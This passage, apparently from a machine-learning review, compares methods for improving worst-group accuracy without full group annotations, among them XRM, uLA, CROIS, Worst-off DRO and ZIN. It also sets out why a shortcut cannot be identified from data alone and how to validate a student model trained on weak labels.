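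The inferred groups were less reliable with other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut every group to the same size instead of using group DRO, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM groups and 71.1% with human annotations. XRM is also not far ahead of BAM, another method without group annotations, which averages 79.8% on the four datasets above in their comparison. JTT averages 58.9% without annotated validation data.

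The rule for choosing the twins also has some indirect support from group annotations. Pezeshki and colleagues justify it by showing that, on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy in the final model tends to be higher when more labels are changed. XRM users can apply the rule without annotations, but would need them to check that it holds on a new dataset.

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) infer the shortcut with a different method, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment). It first trains a network on unlabelled images with self-supervised learning, then fits a linear classifier to the network's features to predict the class. They expect this simple classifier to follow the shortcut and treat minority examples as if they were mislabelled, so its prediction b can replace the missing group information.

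The main model starts from the same pre-trained network and learns with an adjusted score for each class y:

adjusted score = h(x)_y + log P(y | b)

Here h(x)_y is the main model's own score, and P(y | b) is how often class y occurs in the training data when the linear classifier predicts b. If 95% of the images the classifier labels "landbird" are landbirds, the added term favours "landbird" by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The main model then has little left to learn from an ordinary landbird on land, but to classify a waterbird on land correctly, its own scores must favour "waterbird" by more than 2.9. After training, the model predicts from h(x) alone.

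The linear classifier stays fixed while the main model trains, so Tsirigotis and colleagues can also use its predictions to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They report that uLA matches or outperforms leading methods that use annotated validation data. It was also the only method they tested that consistently improved on standard training when some groups were missing from the training data. They tested this on photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects, with some combinations of colour and shape appearing only in the test set. JTT can't give extra weight to a group that has no training examples.

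### Making better use of a few annotations

A small annotated set may help much more if part of it is used for training, rather than all of it for tuning. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) use half of the annotated validation data to retrain the last layer with group DRO and the other half to choose the settings. With 5% of the validation annotations, their method, CROIS, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA. JTT reached 76.0% and 82.2% with the same number of annotations. A third method, which trains a separate network to predict the missing annotations, came close, with 87.1% and 86.7%.

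CROIS can also use group annotations from the training set. With 30% of the training examples annotated, it scored 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. With all of them annotated, ordinary group DRO scored 86.0% and 88.3%. The two methods scored about the same on MultiNLI, and group DRO was two points ahead on CivilComments. Both methods also used a fully annotated validation set, so CROIS reduced the total number of annotations by less than 70%.

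The annotated examples must also be new to the network. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer on examples the network had already seen, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA.

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, avoid guessing each person's group because groups such as race or gender can be sensitive. Their method, Worst-off DRO, minimises the worst-group loss under the least favourable assignment of the examples without group labels. It allows only assignments that keep each group's share of the data close to a known or estimated value. If the true assignment is among these, the loss being minimised is at least as high as the true worst-group loss.

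The least favourable assignment tends to put high-loss examples into small groups that already have a high weight, so for unmarked examples the method relies on much the same signal as an error set. With about 10% of the training examples marked, it raised minority accuracy from 60% under standard training to 65% on Waterbirds, and from 45% to 49% on CelebA. Group DRO, with every example marked, reached 83% on Waterbirds and 80% on CelebA. Only 5 of the 508 marked Waterbirds images came from the smallest group.

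If the group shares come from the marked examples, the guarantee also assumes that annotations are missing at random. This assumption may fail if, for example, people in some groups are less willing to state their race. The choice of settings also depends on group annotations, since Lokhande and colleagues took the five settings with the highest overall accuracy and chose the one with the best minority accuracy.

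### Why data alone can't identify the shortcut

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that no method can identify a spurious feature from inputs and labels alone without further assumptions. In their example, each image has a shape, a colour and a label, all with two possible values. Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Two different processes could have produced this data:

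- Shape determines the label, apart from 25% noise, and the label then influences colour. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- Colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and the label then influences shape. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other.

With the halves mixed together, both processes give exactly the same frequencies:

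| Features that match the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Colour is the shortcut in the first process and shape is the shortcut in the second, but it is impossible to determine from the mixed data alone which process produced it, however large the dataset is. Knowing which half each image came from resolves the ambiguity, because the true feature matches the label equally often in both halves. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists for any dataset of this kind in which the spurious feature is related to the label.

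They then built both versions with handwritten digits and reversed the shortcut in the test data:

| Test accuracy | Shape is the true feature | Colour is the true feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers the halves | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that support the same classifier in every part of the data. It was the only one of the four methods that did well in both versions, and the only one that was given which half each image came from. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers the halves from a biased model.

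Pezeshki and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested XRM on this pair of problems. XRM scored 71% when shape was the true feature, compared with 37% for standard training, and 57% when colour was, compared with 85%. XRM works on the usual benchmarks because their shortcuts are easier to learn than the true features.

Each approach therefore needs an assumption that the data can't confirm:

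| Approach | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Errors of a biased model (JTT, Learning from Failure, XRM) | The shortcut is easier to learn than the true feature |
| Disagreement between two models (SELF) | The models differ mainly in how much they rely on the shortcut |
| Class-balanced retraining | Balancing the classes also makes the groups more balanced |
| uLA | A linear classifier on self-supervised features follows the shortcut |
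| Partial group annotations (CROIS, Worst-off DRO) | Someone has identified the right shortcut, and the marked examples are representative |

Weak–strong disagreement adds the assumption that the student relies on the shortcut less than its teacher does, or at least differently.

Lin and colleagues suggest using information that often comes with the data, such as when or where someone took each photograph. Their method learns to divide the data by this information so that the relation between the shortcut and the label differs as much as possible between the parts. It then penalises features whose best classifier changes across parts. Nobody has to name the shortcut, but its relation to the label must vary with the recorded information.

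### What can be tuned with only weak labels?

Weak labels make it even harder to tell the true feature from the shortcut. On Waterbirds with correct labels, the bird predicts the label perfectly and the background predicts it only 95% of the time, so a method that prefers the better predictor would learn the right feature. In the earlier worked example, the teacher's labels match the true class on 92.3% of inputs but match the background on 93.3%, which makes the background the better predictor.

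Validation with these labels would favour the wrong models. Suppose someone forms groups from the weak labels and the backgrounds and compares three models:

| Model | Overall agreement with weak labels | Lowest agreement in any of these groups | True accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 92.3% | 30% | 100% |
| Follows the background | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the teacher | 100% | 100% | 40% |

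The perfect model ranks last by overall agreement. By worst-group agreement, it ranks above the model that predicts from the background but still below the one that copies the teacher, because 475 of the 675 inputs that seem to belong to the minority are majority inputs with the wrong label.

XRM would have the same difficulty. If its twins relied entirely on the background, they would mark exactly these 675 inputs. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a related method for noisy data treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as a sign of wrong labels, so the mark alone can't distinguish minority-group examples from mislabeled ones.

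Burns and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they found that weak validation labels were a poor basis for deciding when to stop training.

The most direct remedy is a small validation set with true labels. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher has already learned from true labels, so part of that data could be set aside. If 5% of it belongs to the minority, 1,000 random examples would include about 50 from that group. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for the group would be about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large failure but too large to rank similar settings. Someone would also have to label each example's group, and the mix of groups may differ from that in the student's data.

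Disagreement could reduce the number of labels needed. In the worked example with independent errors, 26% of the disagreement set belongs to the minority, so finding 50 minority examples would take about 190 labels instead of 1,000. But these examples overestimate the student's accuracy on the minority. The student is right on 69% of the minority inputs in the disagreement set, compared with 60% of the whole minority. In the version where it copies most of the teacher's minority errors, it is right on 52% of the whole minority but 100% of the minority inputs in the disagreement set, because it agrees with the teacher on every minority input it gets wrong. Disagreement can therefore help find examples to relabel for training, but the validation set should include a random sample.

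Without any true labels, a practitioner could fix the settings in advance, as LaBonte and colleagues did for the 95/5 split, or take them from an annotated dataset with a similar shortcut. Both choices keep the teacher's errors from determining the settings, but they assume that the new data will behave like the old. JTT, for example, needed very different settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though both are image datasets.
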